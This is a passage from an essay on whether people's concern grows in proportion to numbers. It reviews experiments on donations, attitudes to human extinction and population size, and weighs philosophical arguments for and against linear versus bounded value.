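If people give equally to Rokia and to the statistics before any lesson, they have no inconsistency of the kind Small and colleagues set out to see corrected, so the replication doesn't show that people level up. Participants in the original study had real dollar bills in hand, which might explain the difference. But its groups were small, and other studies haven't found the effect either. The kindergarten research by Moche, Karlsson and Västfjäll included four experiments on identified children, also with hypothetical donations. None found larger gifts to them, even when more personal appeals produced stronger feelings. In one experiment, people offered $56 after reading a more personal appeal and $71 after a less personal one.

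Other evidence of levelling down comes from a related inconsistency, in which people give more to one child than to eight with the same need. Moche, Gordon-Hecker and colleagues (2022), in *Thinking, good and bad*, told students in Israel and Sweden about one child or eight children with cancer and asked how much of a possible raffle prize they would donate. Some students decided straight away. Others had to either think hard and rely only on rational considerations, or rate how much four factors, including the number of children, should count.

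In Israel, students who decided immediately promised an average of 65 shekels out of 100 to one child and 39 to eight children. Students who had to deliberate promised 47 to one child and 52 to eight. Only the drop for one child was statistically significant, and the researchers concluded that deliberation lowers the overall value people put on those in need.

The Israeli figures only partly support this conclusion. If we weight the two appeals equally, the average gift fell only slightly, from 52 shekels to 49. Among students who decided straight away, 73% were willing to give something to the eight children, compared with 95% of those told to think hard and 70% of those who rated the four factors. In the larger Swedish sample, deliberation had no significant effect on willingness to help the eight. So levelling down is a real possibility, but we can't treat it as the normal result of careful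 thought.

The effect of deliberation may depend more on what people think about than on how hard they think. Small and colleagues suspected that deliberation could increase help for people who arouse little sympathy at first, such as foreigners. They cite an experiment by Skitka and colleagues on paying for AIDS patients' drugs. When a distracting task made it hard to think, both liberals and conservatives were less willing to subsidise patients they blamed for their infection than other patients. Without the distraction, liberals helped both groups of patients equally, while conservatives still gave less help to those they blamed.

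An explicit argument can also increase giving. Lindauer, Mayorga and colleagues (2020), in *Comparing the effect of rational and emotional appeals on donation behavior*, found this with the philosopher Peter Singer's argument that we have as much reason to save a distant stranger as a child drowning in front of us. Its effect did not differ significantly from that of an emotional appeal with a picture of one child. Singer's argument gives people a reason to help, which arithmetic exercises and instructions to be rational do not.

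### Whether to trust the comparison

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued against treating joint evaluation as the better guide, as a general rule, to what people really value, even though it gives them more information. Joint evaluation can reveal important things that separate evaluation hides, but it can also exaggerate unimportant differences. For example, a shopper who sees two televisions side by side may pay a lot for a difference in picture quality that she would never notice at home.

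The number of patients a project treats differs from picture quality because the two extra patients gain just as much whether or not the donor thinks of a smaller project, so noticing them corrects an oversight. Still, whoever designs a comparison decides what stands out in it. Two hundred polar bears look like a lot next to 100 and very few next to 20,000. When two appeals differ only in a number, it is also obvious which feature interests the researcher, and a participant may multiply because the question looks like an arithmetic problem. A preference should survive a change of comparison to count as idealized, and most of these experiments used only one comparison.

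Joint evaluation can also make people more sensitive to scale without making them more generous. Small and colleagues describe an experiment by Kogut and Ritov in which some participants could give to one child, to a group of children, to both or to neither, while others could give only to the child or only to the group. The preference for the single child disappeared among participants who saw both options, but fewer of them gave anything, and their average gift was lower.

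### Multiplying by thousands and multiplying by billions

Even if better methods led everyone to value saving 200,000 birds exactly 100 times as much as saving 2,000, this wouldn't show that their values were linear at every scale. On the bounded curve r/(r + 1,000,000,000), where r is now the number of birds saved, saving 200,000 birds is worth 99.98 times as much as saving 2,000, which no survey could distinguish from 100. Yet saving a trillion birds provides 99.9% of all the value this curve allows.

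In every experiment described here, a person with this curve would appear to value quantities in exact proportion to their size, but would still place almost no value on a second trillion.

Researchers could ask directly about billions and trillions, but people have even less feeling for quantities that large. When the quantities appear side by side, participants can see the ratio and multiply by it without having any idea of either amount. Judgments about human extinction come closer to the relevant scale, though they depend on much besides numbers. No experiment with birds or kindergarten children can settle whether people ought to keep multiplying, which some philosophers think consistency alone requires.

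## Does hearing about humanity's long future change how bad people think extinction is?

Human extinction would kill about eight billion people and prevent everyone who might have lived later from existing. That second group could be far larger than any number in the experiments on donations and birds. If people's concern for others grows with the number affected once they notice that number, reminding them of humanity's possible future should make extinction seem much worse to them than a catastrophe that leaves some survivors.

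### Parfit's two gaps

In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Almost anyone would rank them in that order from best to worst, so Parfit asked which of the two gaps is bigger. He expected most people to choose the gap between peace and the war that kills 99%. He thought the gap between 99% and 100% was far bigger, because civilization is only a few thousand years old and the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years.

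If the smaller catastrophe kills 80% of eight billion people, the first gap consists of 6.4 billion deaths, and the second consists of 1.6 billion deaths plus the loss of everyone who would have lived later. Someone who counts only deaths will find the first gap four times as big. To find the second gap bigger, she has to think that losing those future lives is worse than 4.8 billion deaths.

People with very different values can think the second gap is bigger. Suppose the future would contain 10^16 lives, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a conservative estimate. If a woman's concern for future people grows in proportion to their number, she will find the second gap bigger as long as each future life counts for more than about one two-millionth of a present death. If another woman's concern levels off at the equivalent of five billion deaths, she will also find the second gap bigger,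 even if she sees hardly any difference between a future with a trillion lives and one with 10^16.

Parfit expected two groups to agree with him for different reasons. Classical utilitarians would regret the lost happiness. Others, who care little about total happiness, would regret losing the highest achievements in science, art and justice, most of which may lie ahead. The second group's preferences could be satiable, since a single long-lived civilization might achieve everything they care about.

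### What people answer, with and without a prompt

In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) put Parfit's question to the public. They first asked 183 Americans about extinction on its own, and 78% said it would be bad. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants gave an average of 6.0 when asked how strongly they felt that extinction needs to be prevented. They gave an average of 5.4 when asked whether reducing the risk matters more than funding areas such as education and health care, where 4 meant equally important. The question named no sums of money, so we can't infer from it how much education funding people would give up.

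The main experiments compared no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. Schubert and colleagues chose 80% instead of Parfit's 99% to make recovery more plausible. Participants counted as finding extinction "uniquely bad" if they thought the difference in badness between 80% dying and everyone dying was greater than the difference between no catastrophe and 80% dying.

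The British and American experiments had a control group and four groups that read altered versions. For one group, the victims were zebras. For another, the catastrophe made people sterile instead of killing them. The third group was reminded to consider the long-term consequences and told that humanity could have a long future if some people survived but would have none if everybody died. The fourth group read that survivors' descendants would live for a very long time in a world better than today's "in every conceivable way", without war, crime or depression.

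The table shows the share who found extinction uniquely bad.

| Version | British public | American public | Oxford students | People devoted to reducing existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No prompt | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Long-term reminder | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Utopian future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

The last column comes from 71 people recruited through an effective altruism newsletter and online groups about existential risk, meaning the risk of extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's potential. All of them had named reducing this risk as their most important cause. Their answers suggest that the question measures something that matters in people's lives, but they don't show whether these people came to their view through reflection or already held it when they joined the cause.

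The researchers explain the low figures without a prompt by suggesting that people feel strongly for the victims and neglect what comes afterwards. The sterility version only partly supports this. Nobody dies in it, yet 53% of the British participants and 71% of the Americans still judged the first gap to be bigger. They may have been thinking of the grief of people who could no longer have children, since the first gap involves four times as many of those people as the second.

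The zebra result suggests a reason for minding extinction that has little to do with population size. Few people have a view about how many zebras there should be, but many would be sorry if there were none. This preference is easy to satisfy, because a few healthy herds are enough. Some people may feel the same way about humanity, and they would find extinction uniquely bad without wanting ever more human lives.

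### A reminder and a promise

The long-term reminder is the closest of these versions to a test of idealization. It contains almost nothing that participants didn't already know, since everyone knows that an extinct species has no future, so a person who changes her answer after reading it has probably corrected an oversight. The share who found extinction uniquely bad roughly doubled in both countries, which is good evidence that many people's first answers leave out something they care about. But half of the British participants and three fifths of the Americans still found the first gap bigger.

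The utopian version changes the facts instead of drawing attention to them. Someone who finds extinction uniquely bad only when it would prevent a utopia cares about the quality of the future. Her considered view would be that actual extinction is uniquely bad only if she also expected a utopia, but the Americans in the first study expected the future to be about as good as the present. Those who expected a better future also thought extinction was worse.

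The utopian text also changed several things at once. It made the future better and very long, and it added that extinction would mean losing all human knowledge and culture. It didn't specify how many people would live, except that humanity would return to its original size after the smaller catastrophe. So the jump to 77% can't show that anyone's value is linear in the number of lives. A person who wants one good civilization to last would give the same answer as a person who wants as many happy lives as possible.

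Beliefs about recovery may also explain some of the increase. Participants without a prompt could reasonably fear that the survivors of a catastrophe that killed 80% of people would never rebuild. For them, the first gap included much of the lost future, so they could care a great deal about that future and still find the first gap bigger. Participants given the reminder read that recovery was possible, and those given the utopian text read that it was certain.

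### Who was counted, and what the wording suggested

Only participants who ranked no catastrophe as best and extinction as worst were asked the question about gaps. This excluded 44 of the 257 people in the British control group and 34 of the 99 in the Oxford one. Some had probably misread the task, but others may have thought it better for everyone to die than for a fifth of humanity to survive in misery. That view is coherent, and excluding the people who hold it makes concern about extinction look more common than it is. As shares of all participants, the British figures for no prompt, the reminder and utopia fall to 19%, 39% and 67%, and the American ones to 16%, 33% and 60%, but the differences between the groups remain large.

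A more serious worry is that participants could tell from the prompts which answer the researchers wanted. The Unjournal, which commissions public evaluations of research, raised this objection to the utopian version after a quick reading, comparing it to leading a witness. The same objection applies to the reminder, which put "the long-term consequences" in bold. None of the five versions mentioned that a long future might also contain a great deal of suffering. If an equally emphatic reminder of this lowered the share, the original result would be evidence that people follow whichever consideration they read last.

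Schubert and colleagues also gave participants the Cognitive Reflection Test, which has questions with a tempting wrong answer and measures how readily people resist their first response. Higher scorers were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad, and the researchers suggest that deliberation might lead people to this view. The link is weaker than it looks in print. For the British sample the paper gives a coefficient of 0.15 and an odds ratio of 1.6, but a coefficient of 0.15 implies an odds ratio of about 1.16, so the printed figure is probably a slip. (The American coefficient of 0.21 does match its printed ratio of 1.2.)

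The correction makes a big difference. Suppose the ratio applies to each right answer on the standard three-question test, and someone with no right answers has a 23% chance of finding extinction uniquely bad. Someone with three right answers would then have a chance of about 32% if the ratio is 1.16, or 55% if it is 1.6. Even the smaller link is only a correlation, and people who do well on such puzzles may differ from others in education or comfort with numbers.

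### Would people rather have ten billion happy people than one billion?

Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022), in *Population ethical intuitions*, asked about numbers directly in nine experiments with 5,776 participants. In one experiment, people compared two civilizations that would last for millions of years and differed only in size, with the larger always ten times as big. One group compared civilizations where everyone was happy, and another compared civilizations where everyone was unhappy. Both groups also compared civilizations whose inhabitants had exactly neutral lives. The table gives the average ratings, where 1 is a strong preference for the smaller civilization, 4 is no preference and 7 is a strong preference for the larger one.

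| Inhabitants | 1,000 or 10,000 | 1 million or 10 million | 1 billion or 10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy | 5.12 | 4.33 | 3.71 |
| Neutral | 4.65 | 3.98 | 3.48 |
| Unhappy | 3.04 | 2.56 | 2.32 |

Participants preferred 10,000 happy inhabitants to 1,000, but they slightly preferred one billion to ten billion. If value rose with the logarithm of population, the preference for the larger population should be equally strong in all three columns, and if value rose linearly, the preference should get stronger. Taken at face value, these participants' concern for additional happy people levels off faster than a logarithm and then turns negative. Asked for the ideal size of a happy civilization, participants gave a median answer of 1.5 million people.

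Much of the fall in the first row seems to come from a dislike of very large populations in general. Neutral lives add no happiness, yet the preference for more of them, in the neutral row, fell almost as steeply. The instructions ruled out overcrowding and promised several Earth-like planets, but some participants still mentioned crowding in their comments. If we subtract the neutral ratings from the happy ones as a rough correction, the preference that happiness itself accounts for falls from 0.47 points at the smallest sizes to 0.23 at the largest.

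The same correction changes the result for suffering. The researchers observed that people preferred fewer unhappy inhabitants more strongly as the numbers rose, but a general dislike of large populations would produce that pattern too. Measured against the neutral ratings, the effect of unhappiness shrinks from 1.61 points to 1.16. It is still much larger than the effect of happiness at every size. So if any of these people's wants are hard to satisfy at very large scales, the wish to prevent suffering is the more likely one.

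Other results in the paper also suggest that extra people count for less when there are already many. Participants thought that adding one very happy person improved an empty world more than it improved a world of ten billion people with neutral lives. The paper describes an earlier survey by the economist Dean Spears, in which only 46% of people thought "many more" than ten billion excellent lives would be better than ten billion.

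### What happened when people had to think hard

Two of the experiments tested the effect of reflection. In the first, participants chose between 1,000 perfectly happy people (+100 on a happiness scale) and a larger population of less happy people. Some participants were told to answer quickly from intuition, and others were told to think long and hard and not to follow their gut reaction blindly.

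The people who thought hard gave more weight to total happiness. When choosing between 1,000 people at +100 and 100,000 people at +70, the intuitive group leaned towards the smaller population (averaging 3.51 out of 7), and the reflective group leaned slightly towards the larger one (4.21). Caviola and colleagues conclude that, after careful reflection, many people might support a broadly total view of value, on which vast numbers of happy people would be extremely good.

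Their figures give less support to the idea that reflection makes people care in proportion to numbers. With the larger population's happiness level at +50, the researchers varied its size from 100,000 to a billion. This ten-thousandfold increase raised the intuitive group's average from 2.71 to 2.91 and the reflective group's from 3.28 to 3.55. Reflection moved people towards the larger population at every size, but size made almost as little difference as it did in the intuitive group. On average, the reflective group still preferred 1,000 perfectly happy people to a billion who were half as happy, although the billion had 500,000 times as much total happiness.

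The experiment also had no group that answered without instructions, so the greater weight that the thinking group gave to totals may be due as much to the other group's hurrying as to its own thinking. Warning people not to follow their gut blindly may itself suggest to them that their first answer is wrong.

In the second experiment, participants compared 1,000 people at +100 with the same 1,000 plus another 1,000 who were less happy but had lives worth living. Reflection again raised support for the larger population, though only from 3.33 to 3.91, just short of indifference. Yet when asked in the abstract whether it is good for such people to come into existence, participants on average clearly said yes. The researchers did not ask them to resolve this conflict, which they could have done either by favoring the larger population or by withdrawing their answer to the abstract question.

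Stijn Bruers, who evaluated the paper for The Unjournal, had only weak confidence in its finding that people think it good to create happy people. He expects answers to depend on which alternative populations people are offered, and thinks that in some contexts people may see creating happy lives as neutral, especially after reflection.

### Caring about distant generations

Other psychologists have measured how far into the future people's concern reaches. In *Caring for Present and Future Generations Alike*, Syropoulos, Law and Young use a questionnaire about longtermism, the view that the welfare of future generations matters as much as that of people alive today and that we can help protect it. Participants rate how much they agree with longtermist principles for 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and a million years ahead. They count as longtermists if they score at least 75 out of 100 for the nearest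 date and no lower for the later ones. In earlier research with the questionnaire, 23.5% of participants met this standard.

These longtermists also showed more moral regard than other people for present generations, for groups they don't belong to and for nature. This is evidence against the suspicion that concern for the distant future comes at the expense of people alive now. But it is evidence about whom longtermists care about, and shows little about how much more they value a future with more generations. Someone who gives the same score to people living in a thousand years and in a million years treats them alike, but may or may not think that a thousand times as many generations matter a thousand times as much.

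Appeals on behalf of future people can also increase moral regard for future generations (Law, Young and Syropoulos, 2025). When participants had to divide a fixed amount of concern, some of what they gave to future people came from their own group's share. Syropoulos (2025) describes the appeals as brief and inexpensive, and reports that more than 8,700 people took part in the three online studies. As with generosity, the appeals may have changed only how much weight people give to future people.

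Concern may also stop at some point in time. Law, Syropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping prescriptive beliefs on seventh generation stewardship and increasing the temporal scope*, study how many generations ahead people think we should consider, starting from a principle of the Haudenosaunee Confederacy and other indigenous peoples. Seven generations of eight billion people would come to 56 billion, easily enough to make extinction uniquely bad in Parfit's comparison. But if a person's concern ended there, another 10^16 lives after the seventh generation would not make extinction any worse to her. Extending her concern to 14 generations would double the number of people she cares about, but her concern would still have a limit.

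A short horizon may in turn reflect doubt more than indifference. Law, Syropoulos and colleagues (2024) point out that the future is uncertain and hypothetical, so people may give later generations less weight because they doubt that those generations will exist or that acting now will help them.

### An experiment that varies the size of the future

No published experiment appears to have varied the number of future people at stake in extinction while keeping the length of the future and the quality of lives the same. ORI's *The End of the World*, a project that the US National Science Foundation is funding until April 2028, will survey how Americans weigh reducing extinction risks against addressing other global problems. It also includes experiments with different messages about risk, but none described in its public summary would vary the size of the future.

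Parfit's method of comparing gaps could address this problem. Participants would read about futures that all last a million years and in which everyone is equally happy. The smallest would contain ten billion lives in total and the largest ten trillion. Each participant would then name the size at which the improvement from the smallest future equals the remaining improvement to the largest. Someone who values additional lives linearly would say about five trillion, and someone who values them logarithmically would say about 316 billion. Someone whose values follow the bounded curve r/(r + 10 billion), where r is the number of lives, would say about 30 billion. Because the question involves no gambles, attitudes to risk wouldn't distort the answers.

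To test the effect of reflection, researchers would randomly assign people to answer with no prompt, after a neutral reminder of what extinction would prevent, or after reading the best arguments for and against caring about additional lives. They would also need to ask a parallel question about neutral lives, to separate concern for happiness from a dislike of large populations, and to report the answers of people who prefer extinction instead of dropping them. Some participants would just calculate the halfway point. Asking participants again a few weeks later, with different numbers and in terms of what they would sacrifice today, would help show whether their answers reflected their values or only arithmetic.

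## Does consistency require caring in proportion to numbers?

Someone who would pay $80 to save 2,000 birds and $88 to save 200,000 may be reporting accurately what she values, or she may be making a mistake. According to a well-known argument, it is a mistake. The argument starts with a single life and runs as follows:

1. Saving a life is worth something.
2. Saving another life like it is worth just as much.
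3. This remains true however many other people exist or are already safe.
4. So saving n such lives is worth n times as much as saving one.

A person who accepts the conclusion has linear values, so a small share of the available resources could never come close to satisfying her. Line 3 is an instance of separability, the principle that the value of adding a life or good does not depend on how many others exist.

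### The case for multiplying

In *One Life Against the World*, Yudkowsky (2007) imagines two deaf children asleep on a railway line. A man drags one clear of the train, then stops to sip a Diet Pepsi, reasoning that he has already done something unimaginably good. Almost anyone would be appalled. Yudkowsky concludes that two lives are worth twice as much as one. He adds that a donor has a duty to fund a cure for a disease that kills 10,000 people over an equally likely cure for one that afflicts 100.

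These examples don't show that consistency requires caring in proportion to numbers. Someone who thought the second child's life was worth 90% as much as the first's would also shout at the man to put down his drink, and any donor who prefers more lives to fewer would choose the cure that saves more people. We may not even need to add lives up. Zhang (2024), in *Individualist theories and interpersonal aggregation*, argues that a moral theory can start from what we can justify to each individual and still make numbers matter without directly counting them.

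In *Scope Insensitivity* (2007), Yudkowsky also tries to explain why large numbers move people so little. In one survey he cites, the stated risk of death from chlorinated drinking water rose 600-fold, but the amount people would pay to avoid it rose only from $3.78 to $15.23. One hypothesis is that people picture a single typical victim and put a price on that picture. Another is that they pay for the satisfaction of having done their duty. If either is right, the survey answers contain almost no information about what people think a larger number is worth, so we can't use them as evidence that its value levels off or that it is linear.

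Yudkowsky (2008), in *The "Intuitions" Behind "Utilitarianism"*, summed up his advice as "shut up and multiply". He gives the example of someone with $100 who can spend $20 on each of five efforts that save 5,000 lives apiece, or all of it on one effort that saves 50,000. Suppose she values each effort separately as r/(r + 1,000), where r is the number of lives it saves. The five small efforts are then worth 0.83 each, or about 4.2 together, and the big one is worth 0.98. She therefore chooses the small efforts, which together save 25,000 fewer people than the big one would.

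She can avoid this without valuing lives linearly if she applies her curve to the total number she saves. Then 25,000 lives are worth 0.96 and 50,000 are worth 0.98, so she chooses the big effort, although she thinks it is only 2% better. The example is a good reason to consider one's choices together, but it doesn't show what shape the curve should have.

Yudkowsky also appeals to mathematical proofs that a consistent person must act as if maximizing expected utility. Maximizing expected utility means giving each outcome a number, its utility, multiplying that number by the outcome's probability, and picking the option with the highest total. The proofs therefore require multiplying utilities by probabilities, but they don't require the utility of saving lives to double whenever the number of lives does.

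The argument for linear value therefore requires separability, which Yudkowsky states explicitly. He thinks the choice to save one life here doesn't depend on how many people already live on the other side of the planet or the universe, because three lives are "one and one and one" whatever else exists.

### The same consistency by dividing

The AI researcher Nate Soares describes what it is like to accept the argument. In *On caring*, a student called Daniel thinks about the birds caught in the Deepwater Horizon oil spill. He decides that he would give three minutes of his time, or $3, to clean one bird. Thousands of birds need cleaning, so he multiplies, and finds with growing horror that he cares about them to the tune of $50,000 or two months' hard work. (That is nearly 17,000 birds, and washing them all would take two months of 14-hour days.)

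Then he thinks of hunger, war and the future of humanity, and he can no longer justify spending even $3 on a bird, because the money would do more good elsewhere. Soares thinks the mistake is trusting our feelings, which he compares to a meter calibrated for about 150 people. He thinks prominent altruists have learned to act on the numbers rather than that they feel more than others do.

But Daniel could have started by asking himself what he would pay to save 200,000 birds. Suppose his answer was $80. Multiplying the $3 he would pay for one bird gives $600,000 for all of them. Dividing the $80 gives a twenty-fifth of a cent for each bird, so he could walk past the one at his feet without guilt. Both calculations remove the inconsistency, and the arithmetic gives no reason to prefer either.

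The computer engineer Wei Dai made this argument in a 2010 post called "Shut Up and Divide?". He had noticed that his concern for humanity as a whole was limited, and inferred that it made little sense to care much about a random stranger. Some participants in the experiments on Rokia seem to have responded similarly, giving her less when they learned about their inconsistency. Dai presented the argument again to effective altruists in *Questioning the Foundations of EA* (2022). He thought the apparent symmetry between the two responses should leave us uncertain, and he didn't recommend dividing.

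Most replies to Dai's post relied on something besides consistency. One commenter argued that our sense of caring evolved in groups of at most a few hundred people, so we should trust it for small numbers and extend it to large ones. Another objected that contempt for outsiders evolved in the same groups, and nobody thinks we should extend that. Others appealed to the kind of person people want to be. Any of these considerations might break the symmetry, but a person could reject them all without contradicting herself.

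But dividing doesn't make a person's wants easier to satisfy. If Daniel values each bird at a twenty-fifth of a cent no matter how many are already safe, his value for birds is still linear, with a much lower weight. Given the argument from abundance, even a weak linear concern could absorb nearly all of a large enough fortune.

He can avoid linear value only by giving up separability. Suppose he values saving r birds at 80r/(r + 25.7) dollars. The first bird is then worth $3 and all 200,000 are worth $80, so both of his first answers were right and consistent with each other. With this curve, he always prefers more birds to fewer and never contradicts himself, though it may sound odd that saving 26 birds is about half as good as saving every bird on the coast.

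### Should it matter how many others there are?

This curve looks worse when other people are helping. If volunteers have already saved 100,000 birds, saving the one at Daniel's feet is worth about a five-millionth of a dollar to him, even though it is just as cold and frightened as it would be if no one had helped the others.

He could answer that he cares about the species, which 100,000 birds are enough to keep going. That concern is coherent, and the people who minded the extinction of zebras may have shared it. But then he values each bird as a means to preserving the species, which explains why he needs no more of them. Separability is about what a life is worth for its own sake, and it is hard to see how the number of other birds could change that.

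Parfit made a similar argument against the view that we should maximize average welfare. On that view, whether it is good to have a child can depend on how well the ancient Egyptians lived, because a happy child lowers the average if the Egyptians were happier. Parfit thought that Egyptology could not be relevant to the decision. A ceiling on the total value of the world creates the same problem. Beckstead and Thomas (2023) argue in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that it is implausible that greatly improving hundreds of millions of lives in extreme poverty would have only trivial value because wonderful things had happened in remote galaxies long ago.

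One kind of bounded curve does better here than the others. On it, n people are worth 1 − e^(−n/s), where s is a large fixed number, so their value never exceeds 1. If m people live elsewhere whatever a woman does, their existence multiplies what she can gain from each of her options by e^(−m/s). Her ranking of the options, including gambles, is therefore the same as if those people didn't exist, though their existence does change how much of her own comfort she would give up for an extra life. So a person can have bounded value and still satisfy a weak form of separability, about how she ranks her options for creating lives.

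This independence breaks down when she doesn't know how many other people there are and the answer is linked to what her own actions will achieve. Beckstead and Thomas show that every view on which large gains sometimes cannot make up for slight losses of probability has this trouble. To see it in numbers, let s be a billion and suppose there is an even chance that 30 billion people live in a distant galaxy that she can never affect. She has two options:

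- With the first, she creates 30 billion trillion people if the distant galaxy is inhabited, and nobody if it is empty. Her chance of success is one half.
- With the second, she creates 30 billion people with a chance of one in two trillion, and only if the distant galaxy is empty.

The first option offers a trillion times as many lives with a trillion times the probability, but on her curve the second is about ten times better. If the galaxy is inhabited, the world is already so close to the ceiling that 30 billion trillion more people add almost nothing.

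She could avoid this by putting the ceiling on the difference she makes instead of on the value of the world. The first option would then be far better, as it should be. But two donors with identical values would disagree about the same rescue if one had already saved billions of people and the other was just starting. It would matter who does the good as well as how much good there is, which fits badly with impartial concern.

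### What Harsanyi proved

Another argument for adding lives up comes from a theorem in Harsanyi's 1955 paper. Harsanyi assumed that, for a fixed group of people, we rank uncertain prospects for each person by that person's expected utility and for the whole group by some expected utility. He also assumed that if two prospects are equally good for every member, they are equally good overall. He proved that the group's utility must then be a weighted sum of the members' utilities. If it also makes no difference who is who, the weights are equal.

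Suppose 100 miners are trapped, and each has the same amount to lose. One rescue plan saves 50 of them, chosen by lot. The other has a 50% chance of saving all 100 and otherwise saves none. Every miner has a 50% chance of surviving under either plan, so the plans are equally good for each of them and therefore equally good overall. It follows that saving 50 miners is worth half as much as saving 100. The same reasoning with other numbers shows that the value of a rescue is proportional to the number of people it saves.

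We can reject the assumption that takes us from each miner to the group. The doctor in the earlier example would rather save 100 people for certain than toss a coin to save 200 or none. If she draws lots to decide which 100 of the 200 to save, each patient has an even chance either way, so Harsanyi's assumption requires her to be indifferent. But she may still think it worse to risk losing everyone at once. Her view is about how deaths are distributed across possible outcomes, which the patients' individual prospects can't capture.

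Harsanyi's theorem concerns a fixed population, so even someone who accepts all of its assumptions learns nothing from it about how many people there should be. We can multiply the sum of utilities by a different positive number for each population size without changing the ranking of prospects for any given population. Total welfare and average welfare therefore both satisfy the assumptions, and so does average welfare multiplied by N/(N + 1 billion), where N is the number of people who ever live. By the last measure, adding people who live as well as everyone else always helps, but by less and less.

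Each person's utility could also have a ceiling. And the utilities describe how good gambles are for people. The economist Amartya Sen pointed out in reply to Harsanyi that this doesn't have to match how much welfare people get.

The theorem therefore supports multiplying by the number of people much better when we save people than when we create them. If eight billion people exist and have equally much to lose, saving all of them is eight billion times as good as saving one. Whether another 10^16 people would make the future any better is a separate question. Philosophers such as John Broome add a form of separability to extend Harsanyi's result that far, so the case for multiplying there still depends on that principle.

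### Why some philosophers cap the value of numbers

If separability leads to linear value, it also implies that a large enough population with lives barely worth living is better than a smaller population, however good the lives in the smaller one are. Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion, and most people find it hard to accept. For example, ten billion people with a welfare of 100 each have a total welfare of one trillion, while ten trillion people with a welfare of 0.2 each, whose lives are barely worth living, have a total of two trillion. If value is linear in total welfare, the second world is twice as good.

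The philosopher Thomas Hurka proposed in "Value and Population Size" (1983) that an extra person adds a lot of value when there are few people and less when there are many. The formula from the last section, average welfare times N/(N + 1 billion), works roughly this way. It gives the smaller world a value of 91 and the larger one 0.2.

The main difficulty arises when we add people to a world that is already large and happy. If ten billion people with a welfare of 50, which is still an excellent life, join the ten billion at 100, the world's value falls from 91 to 71 because the average drops. If we instead add 100 million people with a welfare of −100, a life of torment, the value falls only to 89. So by this measure it would be better to create 100 million people in torment than ten billion people with excellent lives. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius named this the Sadistic Conclusion.

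Parfit considered a different cap in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), a limit on how much value the quantity of happiness can add within any one period, with no limit on how bad suffering can be. Suppose that in an enormous population, one person in every ten billion suffers terribly and everyone else has a wonderful life. If they all live in the same century, the value of the happiness reaches its limit while the suffering keeps adding up, so the outcome is very bad, but if the same lives are spread over many centuries, ten billion at a time, the outcome is very good. Parfit called this the Absurd Conclusion.

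He could have avoided it by capping the badness of suffering as well. But then, once enough people were in agony, torturing another million would hardly make the world worse. Beckstead and Thomas find caps on badness especially hard to believe, because further years of a bad life don't seem to get any less bad. Participants who compared civilizations in research by Caviola and colleagues seem to agree, since unhappiness swayed them much more than happiness did.

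Other philosophers explain the cap by saying that a future is good partly because of the variety of lives in it. The saturationism that MacAskill describes is a similar view, on which more welfare stops adding value once enough similar lives exist. Variety might explain why a world with a million copies of the same happy life seems much less than a million times as good as a world with one.

The other copies make no difference, however, to the person living a copied life. Suppose a woman is drowning in Lyon, and somebody exactly like her, with the same history, is alive on a distant planet. If only variety mattered, saving her would be worth almost nothing. Most people who value variety would therefore treat it as one good among several, and the value of lives for their own sake would still need a separate ceiling.

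Valuing variety may not set a very low limit on how much someone wants either. If lives can differ in just 100 independent yes-or-no respects that matter, there are about 10^30 different kinds of life. That is 100 trillion times the 10^16 future lives in Bostrom's conservative estimate, so someone who wanted one of each could still use every resource within reach.

### A gamble with infinite expected value

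The proofs that Yudkowsky relies on can also be turned against linear value. Suppose a person's utility has no ceiling. Then there is some outcome worth at least 2 to her, another worth at least 4, another worth at least 8, and so on forever. Offer her a gamble with a 1/2 chance of the first, a 1/4 chance of the second, a 1/8 chance of the third, and so on. Each possible prize adds at least 1 to the expected utility:

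½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

The sum is infinite, even though she is certain to win a finite prize. This is a version of the St Petersburg gamble, which mathematicians have discussed since the eighteenth century.

A gamble with infinite expected utility conflicts with continuity, a standard axiom of expected utility theory. Continuity implies that if X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, then a small enough chance of X, with Z otherwise, is worse than getting Y for certain. Let X be the gamble, Y a good century for everyone alive, and Z nothing at all. A one-in-a-trillion chance of X still has infinite expected utility, because an infinite sum divided by a trillion is infinite. The same is true of any chance above zero, so no chance of X is small enough to be worse than Y, and the axiom fails.

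Beckstead and Thomas point out another oddity. The gamble is better than any finite prize, so whatever she wins, she would rather swap it for a new ticket. Suppose she holds one ticket and can exchange it for another that pays out independently. She knows that whatever the first ticket pays, she will wish she had the second. But the two tickets are equally good now, so knowing this gives her no reason to exchange them.

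A defender of linear value can restrict the axioms to gambles with finitely many possible outcomes. The standard proofs still work for these gambles, and linear utility satisfies all the axioms. One objection to the restriction is that the axioms seem no less reasonable for gambles with infinitely many possible outcomes. The statistician Leonard Savage's axioms for rational choice have no such restriction, and Peter Fishburn showed in 1970 that they imply that utility is bounded.

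The defender could also deny that anyone in a finite universe will ever face such a gamble. But a person who gives even a slight probability to an infinite universe, or to physics that allows ever larger prizes, already faces something like it.

Even if utility must be bounded, value need not be. As with the doctor, a person's utility could level off only because she is cautious about gambles, and she might still want every resource she could get without risk.

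### Reckless, timid or intransitive

Finitely many prizes are enough to cause trouble. Beckstead and Thomas imagine someone on her deathbed with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a 99.9% chance of ten years. He then keeps offering new swaps, each multiplying the years by ten and the probability by 0.999.

The table compares a person who values every additional year of life equally with one who values r more years at r/(r + 100). For the second person, another century would provide half of all the value she could get from living longer.

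| Swaps | Years offered | Probability | Expected years (linear) | Expected share of the ceiling (bounded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% | 1 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% | 10 | 9.1% |
| 5 | 100,000 | 99.5% | about 99,500 | 99.402% |
| 6 | 1 million | 99.4% | about 994,000 | 99.392% |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | less than 1 in 10^21 | about 10^49,978 | almost 0 |

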